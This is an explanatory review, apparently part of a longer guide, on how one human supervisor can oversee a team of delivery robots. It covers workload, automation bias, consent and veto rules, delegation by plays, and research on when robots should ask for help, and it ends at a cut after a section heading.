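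After a small drop, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same. After a small rise, they tended to rate it the same or lower. People seem to carry over some of the strain or ease from the clip before. With changes of eight or more, this pattern faded, and accuracy began to fall when the number rose.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and, where possible, removing many at once, so that the large change resets the operator's sense of workload. Their advice rests on patterns in averages, without significance tests, and on seven-second clips, which are very different from a dinner rush. A delivery company loses little by adding robots one by one, so it might as well do that. The evidence is too weak to justify removing them in batches, which would keep some on the street longer than necessary.

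### Boredom in quiet periods

Too little work is also a problem. Attention drifts during long stretches of routine monitoring, and as Wang and colleagues point out, a rare hazard then suddenly requires a lot of attention. Better robots could make this worse. If each of the six delivery robots needed 30 seconds of help only once an hour, the supervisor would be busy about 5 percent of the time and get one request every ten minutes on average.

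Most of these experiments were far too short to show boredom. Participants at Waterloo monitored the robots for two minutes at a time, and Xu and colleagues' missions lasted seven minutes. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours, and no workload estimate fell below 25, the threshold for having too little to do. This is not good evidence that the commanders were always engaged, because on the shift they shared, one still scored about 36 while waiting for the other to launch the mission. The averages used to fill in missing measurements may have kept the scores from falling much lower.

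A company can check its logs for signs of boredom. If supervisors take longer to answer the first request after a quiet half-hour than a request during a moderately busy half-hour, their attention has probably drifted. A nearly idle supervisor should answer faster, because no other robot needs attention.

### Over-reliance on automation that is usually right

When a robot's proposals are almost always good, checking them rarely changes anything, so a supervisor gradually stops checking. Suppose every request from the six delivery robots is a proposed detour, and one in 200 is unsafe. A supervisor who spends 56 percent of the time on requests, at 30 seconds each, handles about 67 an hour and sees an unsafe one about every three hours (all figures are illustrative). Someone who approved every detour without looking could therefore appear to be doing the job well for a whole morning.

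In OFFSET, the software that chose vehicles for each task picked physical and simulated drones alike. One commander recalled selecting only simulated drones by hand while a safety crew was near the physical ones, because launching a physical drone by mistake could have hurt someone. A commander used to the software choosing well might not have thought to do this.

Relying on automation can be a sensible use of limited attention if the drones handle most problems well. One of Xu and colleagues' pilots, supervising 15 drones, gave up on flying any of them manually and decided to "just let it go". Neither Xu and colleagues nor Adams and colleagues planted bad proposals to see whether anyone would catch them, so their studies can't show how often people trust automation too much.

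Approving requests too quickly to have looked at the camera view is one warning sign that a supervisor's attention is strained. A more direct test is to mix some unsafe detours into a simulated shift and count how many the supervisor approves. The unsafe detours need to be rare, because a supervisor who expects one in every ten requests will check more carefully than they would with real robots on the street.

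### Whether touch cues and mixed-reality maps help

If a supervisor's eyes are overloaded, it seems reasonable to use another sense. Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 people and a vest containing 40 small vibrating motors. Participants monitored one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three others converged on it. They used camera views, the vest, or both. The vest vibrated at a spot matching the direction of each approaching vehicle.

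People rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, with or without the cameras. When monitoring a drone, their average SART score rose from 16.0 with cameras alone to 21.5 in both vest conditions. NASA-TLX workload didn't differ significantly, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a small increase.

The measured benefit is narrow. The ratings show that people felt better informed. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards, but Wang and colleagues don't say how accurate these reports were. The simulator had every vehicle's position, whereas a real vest would depend on a robot's sensors. With six robots, the vest would also have to indicate which robot was in danger, which the experiment didn't test.

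Mixed-reality maps use a headset to show a miniature of the area, with the robots moving through it. In *HORUS* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2025), 20 people searched offices and labs with two real robots. Half used such a map, and half drove the robots by joystick using the camera view. The map group finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average, 23 percent faster than the joystick group. They were also less frustrated, although their overall workload was about the same and their training took 18 minutes, compared with 7 for the joystick group.

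However, the map group could also set a destination and let a robot drive there by itself, while the joystick group had to steer the whole way. This difference alone could explain the time saved, since one robot could keep moving while the person dealt with the other. Xu and colleagues' pilots also used a mixed-reality map and mostly liked it, but the experiment did not compare it with another interface. The pilots' awareness of the drones still dropped sharply when the number of drones rose from five to ten.

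The evidence is therefore stronger for touch cues, but only for self-rated awareness of a single vehicle. Neither experiment shows that a mixed-reality map in itself helps someone supervise several robots. To find out, a company would have to give two groups of supervisors the same robots and information but different displays.

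## Choosing which decisions need the supervisor's consent

A better display might help a supervisor answer requests faster, but a company can also reduce the number of requests by letting the robots decide more for themselves. It has to choose which types of decision still need consent, because a robot that asks before passing every litter bin wastes the supervisor's time, and one that crosses a main road without asking could hurt someone.

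### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation in their 1978 report on undersea robots. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The ten levels reduce to four basic rules:

| Rule | Levels | What the robot does | If the supervisor isn't looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor decides | 1–4 | Offers no options, several options or one suggestion, then waits for an order | It waits |
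| Consent rule | 5 | Proposes an action and carries it out after approval | It waits |
| Exception rule | 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the supervisor vetoes it in time | It acts |
| Full delegation | 7–10 | Acts, and may or may not report this afterwards | It acts |

The last column shows the main difference between the consent and exception rules. Carefully checking every proposal takes about as much attention under either rule. The exception rule saves attention only when the supervisor skips some checks, and the robot then acts on those proposals unchecked, whereas under the consent rule it would stand still.

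A company can also use plays, which are named plans that the supervisor calls and adjusts. Plays don't fit on a single level, because the supervisor picks the plan and the robots decide how to carry it out.

Different decisions on the same robot can have different levels of automation. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat flying a drone, navigating it and managing its mission as separate tasks, and criticise earlier experiments for assigning one level to all three. Similarly, a delivery robot can steer itself along the pavement but ask for the supervisor's consent before crossing each road.

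### Leaving the decision to the supervisor

If the supervisor decides, the robot stops and the supervisor works out what to do. This takes the full interaction time, 30 seconds in the delivery team. Leaving the decision to the supervisor makes sense when the robot has nothing useful to propose, for example when a customer has given the wrong address.

Requiring consent works badly when the supervisor is overloaded, because a robot without orders achieves nothing. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, one overloaded participant left a drone circling a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. The supervisor may also know less than the robot, for example when a camera view misses a cyclist that the robot's other sensors have detected.

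### Asking for approval

The consent rule saves time if checking a plan is quicker than making one. If the delivery supervisor could check a proposed detour in 10 seconds (an illustrative figure), the ideal estimate of fan-out would rise from 10 robots to 28 (270/10 + 1). But checking isn't always quick. In one US Air Force experiment with simulated drones, people took longer to plan routes when the software did more of the planning, because they spent time verifying its imperfect suggestions (summarised in Ruff and Calhoun, 2013, *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*).

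Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) ran the best-known experiment in favour of the consent rule. They compared it with manual control and the exception rule, using participants who supervised up to four simulated drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that the consent rule produced the best performance, situation awareness and trust. When the automation was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones grew, but it improved when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

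Accounts differ on what Ruff and other colleagues found in a 2004 follow-up. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence for the consent rule, but Cummings and Mitchell say the follow-up found no difference. The evidence for better performance under the consent rule therefore comes mainly from one experiment, with at most four drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also point out that constant requests for approval could overwhelm a supervisor with more vehicles.

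Performance in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was worst when software suggested schedules, the condition they considered closest to the consent rule. This is only weak evidence against the rule. Participants still had to arm and fire each drone's weapons by hand, so the software was closer to level 4 than to level 5.

Approval can also fail because people don't understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, and in others the aircraft's automation carried out a sensible instruction inappropriately.

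In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots often missed conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They had particular trouble with conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

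A delivery supervisor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a robot asks to pass a van on the left, and its planned path also crosses a cycle lane. The supervisor looks at the van, agrees that left is better and approves the whole path without noticing the cycle lane. The request should therefore show the full path and highlight anything beyond the detour, because a button labelled only "Pass on left?" would hide the cycle lane crossing.

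Approval can also become automatic. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others with four, six and eight simulated combat drones, in which people got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" and, as a result, attacked more objects that weren't targets. Ruff and Calhoun similarly report that when the software did more of the work, people could become complacent and miss a bad route after a run of good ones.

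Asking for approval less often probably helps. If the robots ask only about entering the roadway, the supervisor has more time for each request and a better reason to check it.

### Acting unless the supervisor objects

Under the exception rule, the robot doesn't have to wait for a busy supervisor to approve a good plan. One group in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment worked this way and had up to 30 seconds to veto each firing. Occasionally, a chat message removed a target from the list. A participant who missed or forgot the message could let the drone destroy the wrong target.

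This group did best on questions about what was currently happening, probably because they had fewer actions to carry out and more time to watch. But they destroyed more wrong targets than people using the two intermediate kinds of software. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, in which people don't look for evidence against what the computer recommends.

The evidence for this is weak. Across all four groups, participants destroyed only eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. People who armed and fired everything by hand also made more of these mistakes than the intermediate groups, which automation bias can't explain.

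*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the exception rule did best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets. A company that counted only completed tasks would choose the exception rule and might not discover the problem until it caused serious harm.

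The exception rule has also failed in war. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, US Patriot missile crews in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. They did not veto it, and the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. A longer veto window might not have prevented this, because the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training.

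In a delivery team, the window may close before the supervisor has even looked. Under the same queueing assumptions as before, a supervisor with six robots would be busy with another one about 48 percent of the time when a new proposal arrived. Suppose they finish with that robot and then turn straight to the proposal, ahead of any others. These illustrative figures leave out the time needed to judge the proposal:

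| Veto window | Proposals the supervisor reaches too late |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 34% |
| 30 seconds | 17% |
| 60 seconds | 6% |

The exception rule is therefore suitable only for actions that the company would accept without anyone reviewing them. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that the rule is suitable for releasing weapons, but think that more automation may be appropriate for reconnaissance.

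### Delegating a decision completely

Full delegation takes almost none of the supervisor's attention during the shift, but someone still has to set limits on what the robots may do and check afterwards whether those limits were sensible.

A robot could meet a situation that nobody considered when setting those limits. For example, a robot allowed to choose any path on the pavement could roll through wet concrete or between café tables, and the supervisor might learn about it only when someone complains.

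Delegating too much can also make it harder to step in later. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes earlier jet simulator trials in which several drones divided a complex mission among themselves. This high level of autonomy reduced pilots' situation awareness and control and made them complacent.

### Delegating by plays

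The OFFSET commanders used plays to direct many vehicles at once, and a delivery supervisor could do the same. For example, if a water main bursts on Mill Street, the supervisor might call a play named "clear the street". Robots on Mill Street would drive to the nearest clear corner, and the others would plan routes around it. The supervisor gives one instruction instead of answering up to six requests, and can adjust details such as which corner to use.

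Heilemann and colleagues say that a task for an uncrewed vehicle should specify what to do, where and when to do it, which constraints apply, and how to set priorities. For the play "clear the street", a constraint might be that no robot may enter the roadway. If the play leaves this out, the robots' software will decide whether they enter it.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an opponent with the same number. Depending on the experiment, participants could call automated plays, direct robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

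In the first experiment, being able to delegate this way helped people win more often and finish sooner when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their reported workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how detailed the instructions were and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The more flexible interfaces worked better with four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight robots.

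Perhaps people with eight robots didn't have enough time to choose between so many ways of giving instructions. If so, a supervisor with many robots would be better off with a few simple plays. The delivery team has six robots, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its supervisor would have time to choose between that many options. RoboFlag also suits plays unusually well because all the robots are trying to win the same game.

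Heilemann and colleagues studied German Air Force pilots directing uncrewed aircraft from a jet simulator. The pilots could give a task to one aircraft or to a whole team, and planning software divided up the team's tasks. Delegating to the team was faster and left less room for error, but in some situations the pilots needed to direct individual aircraft.

Other support for plays comes from opinions rather than measured performance. Ruff and Calhoun describe a design that lets people switch between flying a drone by hand and calling plays by voice. Nineteen drone operators who saw a demonstration gave the design promising ratings.

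Plays fail when the robots carry out the plan in a situation it doesn't fit. When the supervisor calls "clear the street", one robot on Mill Street may already be at its customer's door, and it would drive away with the food just as the customer comes out. The play could exempt robots within a few metres of their destination, but its designer will probably have missed other cases. The supervisor should be able to preview what each robot will do and take individual robots out of the play.

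### Recent cockpit and naval designs

Recent military designs combine several of these rules, but researchers have not yet tested most of the designs' claimed benefits. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a display for fighter pilots who manage a group of drones. If a missile launcher appears near the target, for example, planning software suggests alternative plans and the pilot chooses one.

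The display shows the plans side by side, with each plan's estimated chance of success, how well it meets the mission's objectives, and its risks. Yellow and red icons mark problems, and the pilot can open a more detailed view or compare the drones' assignments on a map. This might improve on the poor feedback that Olson and Sarter found. In earlier tests of similar displays, airline and drone pilots could recognise abnormal conditions, but that is easier than judging a complicated plan. Ernst and colleagues have yet to evaluate the new display with fighter pilots.

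van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, propose different rules for different actions by a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of each other, go ahead without approval, and the supervisor can override them afterwards where this is physically possible. Safety-critical actions need approval, and the team can lock this requirement before a mission so that nobody can switch it off.

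However, one version of what van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution" also lets a boat act when a visible countdown runs out. Nobody has to approve that action, so the boat is following the exception rule. A delivery company that copied this design would have to decide whether its robots should act or stay put when the countdown ends, and name the rule accordingly.

Two naval experts tried the first interfaces, and two others tried one that combined different levels of automation. They preferred different levels for different parts of a decision. This is useful feedback on the design, but four people's opinions can't show that the design prevents mistakes. Van Tuijn and colleagues say they have not yet fully evaluated its benefits.

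### The cost of mixing rules

Giving each decision its own rule can confuse the supervisor. In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people assigned new photography tasks to drones and then planned the drones' new routes. The experiment varied how much of each step the software did, and people finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation.

A follow-up study with more work again found better performance when the levels were similar. It also found evidence of mode confusion. With mixed rules, a delivery supervisor might leave a bad proposal unanswered, expecting the robot to wait, when it will go ahead after 30 seconds.

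A company should therefore use only a few rules and apply the same one to closely related steps. Requests that need approval should look clearly different from those with a countdown. It also seems unwise to let each supervisor choose their own rules, because the choice may reflect their personality rather than the risk to a pedestrian. In another Air Force experiment that let people choose, highly extraverted people picked a setting where actions went ahead unless they vetoed them, while less extraverted people picked one that required their consent.

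### Sorting the decisions

The procedure below is untested as a whole, but it addresses the failures found in these experiments. For each type of decision, the company can ask:

1. **Is the action cheap to undo?** If so, delegate it. If the supervisor might know something that would change the decision, use the exception rule instead.
2. **If not, is there time to ask?** Compare the time available with the longest waits during the busiest hour. If there isn't enough time, the robot has to decide within strict limits, and it should choose its safe fallback when in doubt.
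3. **If there is time, who has the better information?** If the robot can make a good proposal and the supervisor can check it, use the consent rule. If the supervisor has important information that the robot lacks, let the supervisor decide. If the supervisor can't check the proposal, approval is only a formality, and the company should set limits on the action or forbid it.

Here is how four decisions might come out for the delivery team, with illustrative times:

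| Decision | Cheap to undo? | Time available | Better information | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a parked van while staying on the pavement | Yes, the robot can back up | A few seconds before it blocks others | Robot | Full delegation |
| Take another street to avoid reported roadworks | Yes, at the cost of a few minutes | 60 seconds before the turning | Robot knows the route; supervisor may know about a street market | Exception rule |
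| Enter the roadway to get past a van | No, not once traffic is coming | Several minutes, if the robot can wait clear of the ramp | Robot measures distances; supervisor understands the scene | Consent rule |
| Hand over an order when the customer's code doesn't work | No | Several minutes | Supervisor, who can phone the customer or shop | Supervisor decides |

Based on the earlier estimate for a 60-second window, the supervisor would miss about 6 percent of the proposals to change street. This is tolerable because a mistake usually means a late meal. A dangerous crossing on the other street would still need its own approval.

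Entering the roadway involves two decisions. The supervisor can judge whether using the road is reasonable, but a gap in the traffic may close before they approve. The robot should therefore choose when to go, and stay on the pavement if its sensors detect a vehicle. Approval should expire after a short time because the scene may have changed.

Delegating only the pavement detours could reduce the supervisor's workload. Suppose these detours account for two-thirds of all stops. The average time between one robot's requests would then triple, from 270 to 810 seconds. The remaining requests are probably harder, so suppose each takes 45 seconds instead of 30. With six robots, the supervisor would be busy about 31 percent of the time, down from 56 percent.

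The company could use that time to add robots, but it should first find out how long careful approval takes. If supervisors need a minute to check a road entry properly, adding robots would push them back to approving without looking. Once the company has settled on the rules, it can record each one in the work agreement with the reason for it.

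## Deciding when a robot should ask for help

A rule can require approval for every road entry, but it can't list in advance every situation a robot can't handle, such as a van blocking its path. When a robot is allowed to decide alone, it still has to judge on the spot whether to ask for help. Asking is worthwhile if the supervisor's decision would be enough of an improvement on the robot's to justify the wait and the use of attention that another robot could have used.

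### Comparing the answer with the wait

Suppose a delivery robot has stopped behind a van and could choose a way around it alone. On some scale of value, the supervisor's decision is worth 10, the robot's own decision is worth 6, and each second of waiting costs 0.05. (These numbers, and the variations on them below, are illustrative.) If the supervisor takes 40 seconds to respond on average, then:

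value of asking = 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8

Suppose the robot's own decision is worth 6 on average, and the supervisor's is worth 10 minus 0.05 for each second the robot waits. The robot should ask for help if the average response takes less than (10 − 6) / 0.05 = 80 seconds. If the average response takes 120 seconds, asking is worth only 4, and the robot should decide for itself.

Response time depends on the size of the team. By the earlier queueing estimates, a robot in a team of four waits 11 seconds for the supervisor and then needs 30 seconds of help, for a total of 41 seconds. In a team of ten, the total is 91 seconds, so the same question about the same van is no longer worth asking. But if all ten robots stopped asking, the queue would clear and asking would be worthwhile again. The robot should therefore base its calculation on the current queue, because a long-run average would often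 be wrong.

The supervisor's attention also has a price. If one other robot stands still during the 30 seconds of help, that adds 1.5 to the cost, and the break-even point falls from 80 seconds to 50. (Which of the two robots should go first is a question of priority.)

The supervisor's decision won't always be worth 10, either. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that passing a decision to a person doesn't work if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. If a blurred camera view reduces the value of the supervisor's decision to 7, asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 20 seconds.

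### An assistant that asked badly

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed a much fuller version of this comparison after their software made some embarrassing mistakes. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Friday wasn't a robot, but it had the same problem. Asking users whether they would make it to a meeting was usually more reliable than letting Friday decide, but they might not answer while their colleagues sat waiting.

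The first version of Friday learned from each user's past choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues wasted time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without an answer.

The time-out reduced the waiting but caused other failures. One Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rules didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

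A delivery robot that asks for help could block a wheelchair ramp indefinitely while it waits for an answer, or it could drive into the road because nobody replied within a fixed time.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues proposed the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who holds the decision and for how long. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. D stands for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting. Under the strategy HDHA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, gives the human more time and finally makes the decision itself.

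To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each. For a strategy that asks the human and takes the decision back at time T, it is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

P(t) is the probability density of the human responding at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until t. The first term covers the cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers those where the agent has to decide after the wait has already lost some value.

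The best strategy varied a lot with the circumstances. Users took about five minutes to respond at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, letting Friday decide immediately was worth 14.8 in the model, asking first was worth 41.9, and asking and then waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting where the user was away from the department and had only a passive role, asking first was worth 14.6, the same as not asking.

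The new version of Friday used a planning method that weighs each action by its likely later consequences. It ran around the clock from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues say that it never repeated the earlier catastrophic mistakes, and that its remaining errors were mostly asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the users were the research group itself and there was no comparison group. The new version also heavily penalized wrongly cancelling a meeting, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the sequences.

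A company with steady conditions may not need such an elaborate planner. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code for one of Friday's decisions, when to close bidding for a presentation slot. The code always asked first and decided later, and bidding closed at times similar to those under the planner.

### When a deadline pays

In the van example, a time limit on the request would be a mistake if the supervisor is equally likely to respond in any given second, however long the robot has already waited. After a minute of silence, the expected further wait is still 40 seconds, a loss of 2, and the supervisor's decision is still worth 4 more than the robot's, so the robot should keep waiting. A 20-second limit would reduce the value of asking from 8 to about 6.8.

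Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely if the chance of a response stays constant and the penalty for waiting doesn't accelerate.

The robot should keep waiting as long as the chance of an answer in the next second, multiplied by the advantage of having that answer, is greater than the cost of the second. In the example, this is 1/40 × 4 = 0.1, compared with a cost of 0.05. A finite deadline becomes optimal if one of these assumptions changes:

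- **Waiting gets more expensive.** If people are queueing behind the robot and the cost per second rises by 0.001 every second, it reaches 0.1 after 50 seconds. The robot should then decide for itself.
- **Silence becomes a bad sign.** Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the supervisor never saw the request. After 55 seconds without an answer, that chance has risen to 50 percent, and waiting longer no longer pays.
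- **The robot's own decision improves.** If the robot edges forward and gets a better view of the gap, its decision may become worth more than 8. The supervisor's advantage is then too small to wait for.
- **A large cost is about to fall due.** If the company must refund the customer after 90 seconds, and the refund costs more than 2, the robot should decide just before then.

When an operator doesn't answer a request, the most common reason is probably that they haven't seen it. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, unseen requests caused much longer waits than the queue did. A robot that gets no reply may therefore do better to send a second, louder alert than to decide for itself.

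When the deadline arrives, the robot should take the best action it can take without help. This may be its safe fallback, such as pulling in beside a wall, rather than the manoeuvre it was asking about.

### Buying time

A robot can often reduce the penalty for waiting. Suppose the delivery robot can back up to a wide stretch of pavement, with a penalty of 1 for the move and only 0.01 for each second it waits there. If the average response takes 120 seconds, asking is worth 10 − 1 − 1.2 = 7.8 with the move and 4 without it, so the robot should back up and ask.

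The move is worthwhile if the average response time is between 25 and 300 seconds. If the supervisor responds faster, the move saves too little waiting, and if they respond more slowly, the robot should decide alone. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where delaying actions were most useful when the chance of a response was neither very high nor very low.

They also proved that no fixed number of delays is best in every situation. In Friday's case, each postponement annoyed people more than the last, so the planner effectively forbade a fourth. A delivery robot that keeps sending the customer a new arrival time needs a similar limit.

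### Asking when the robot is unsure

To make these comparisons, the robot has to estimate how good its own decision is. In most recent research, the robot uses some measure of uncertainty for this and asks for help when the measure passes a threshold.

The right threshold for asking depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Assuming the supervisor would always decide correctly, if a wrong decision would be 10 times as bad as asking, the robot should ask when it has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong decision would be 100 times as bad, the robot should ask when that chance is above 1 percent. A single threshold for all decisions will therefore produce too many questions about litter bins, too few about cycle lanes, or both.

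*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known method, KnowNo, which is designed for robots that plan with a language model. If such a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it may confidently pick the metal one. KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and measures the model's confidence in each option.

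These confidence figures aren't reliable on their own, so Ren and colleagues calibrated them on 400 example situations with known right answers. For each example, they subtracted the model's confidence in the right answer from one. In the basic version, they would sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st for the robot to be right 85 percent of the time. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in which the model has at least 20 percent confidence. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

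For example, a delivery robot's model might assign a 55 percent probability to passing the van on the left, 30 percent to waiting and less than 10 percent to any other option. Two options are above the 20 percent threshold, so the robot asks for help.

This procedure, conformal prediction, guarantees the chosen success rate even if the model's confidence estimates are poor, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also applies only to the average across situations, so a robot that succeeds 85 percent of the time overall could still fail most of the time in rare situations.

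Robots using KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' method, asked for help 10 to 24 percent less than robots using simpler methods, but they still asked often. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, help raised task success from 38 to 74 percent. The arm asked at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. The researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous, so an ordinary delivery round should need fewer questions. But KnowNo doesn't account for how busy the supervisor is, and the robot asks even when either remaining option would be fine.

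### What newer methods add

For teams of robots, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that keeps a separate set of options for each robot, so the user can see which robot needs help. Other robots can sometimes provide that help.

KnowNo also can't distinguish between uncertainty about what the person wants and inability to do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates the two. The robot generates several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model picks the outcomes that fit the instruction. If only one fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks a question, and if none does, it asks a person to correct its movements. In the delivery team, the supervisor could answer the question with a click, but correcting the movements might mean driving the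 robot past the van.

In one task, placing a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6 percent of the time steps with this method. They intervened for 10 percent when they watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and for 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control model disagreed. However, Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step because they considered answering easier than correcting a movement. A supervisor who first has to look at an unfamiliar street needs much more time than that to answer.

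Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) points out that methods like KnowNo don't directly apply to these models, because they have no list of steps to choose from. Some of them also don't produce probabilities for their movements. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the current situation with the same stage of earlier successful attempts to estimate the chance that this attempt will succeed. For example, an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps an object, but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted it.

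Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, base the threshold for asking for help on the outcomes of whole tasks, since one slightly odd movement often doesn't matter. They run the robot on practice tasks at many thresholds, keep the thresholds that give convincingly few failures, and choose the one that needs the least help. In simulation, this met the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings. With one model, the success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the robot asked equally often but at random moments.

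The robots asked for help at 21 to 49 percent of decision points on average, depending on the model, and success rose by only 9 to 11 points. The expert they asked was another trained model, which answered immediately. A human supervisor couldn't run many robots that asked this often. The threshold also must be recalibrated whenever the robot learns from the answers, so a company that updates its software weekly would need new test runs each week.

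### Robots that are confident and wrong

A serious objection to all these triggers is that the robot's confidence may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, where the robot most needs help and has the fewest examples for calibrating that confidence.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested in simulation whether the confidence of a widely used vision-language-action model could distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Given one of each, a useful confidence score should usually rate the failed attempt as riskier. The model's confidence did so about 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The model had learned to imitate demonstrated movements, which doesn't teach it whether an attempt is going well. It can miss an object and then continue with high confidence as if it were holding it.

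After Godwin trained the model on which attempts had succeeded and which had failed, the figure rose to about 74 percent, so the score still got about a quarter of these comparisons wrong. The share of tasks the model completed fell from 58 to 55 percent, perhaps because the training also changed its movements. A small separate predictor, which did not affect the movements, got 64 percent of the comparisons right, but the test was too small to show which approach was better.

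This result comes from one model on one set of simulated tasks, and other robots may estimate their own reliability more accurately. But a company shouldn't assume this without checking confidence scores against real outcomes, especially in unusual conditions such as snow or roadworks. Decisions that could hurt someone should still need human consent, however high the robot's confidence score is. The robot should also ask for help when there are outward signs of trouble, such as standing still for too long, because these don't depend on the score.

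### Learning when help will help

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tried to improve on simple outward signs. Their asking policy learned from 134 simulated exploration runs, some with simulated human help. It also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person stepped in. Training rewarded alerts that led to useful help and penalized alerts when the robot would have managed anyway. This is close to the comparison in the van example, with the value of each decision learned from experience.

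In the test, 20 people, mostly novices, each supervised one four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check the labels on objects the robot had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. The fixed thresholds triggered an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

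| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did significantly better than the fixed thresholds on all four measures. Multiplying the averages suggests that it removed about five unhelpful alerts per session and perhaps one helpful alert. About two-thirds of the total reduction in workload came from having alerts at all, so a company without alerts could start with simple thresholds. But most of the gain in explored area came with the learned policy. People's trust in the robot and their ratings of the alerts' usefulness didn't differ significantly.

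The main limitation for a supervisor of several robots is that the study tested only one. That robot sent an alert about every 56 seconds, so six like it would send one about every nine seconds, and a supervisor who needs 30 seconds for each could not keep up. The policy also learned from simulated people who responded immediately, so it could not learn that asking is worth less when the supervisor is busy. Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots competing for a supervisor's attention to future work.

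### Finding both errors in the logs

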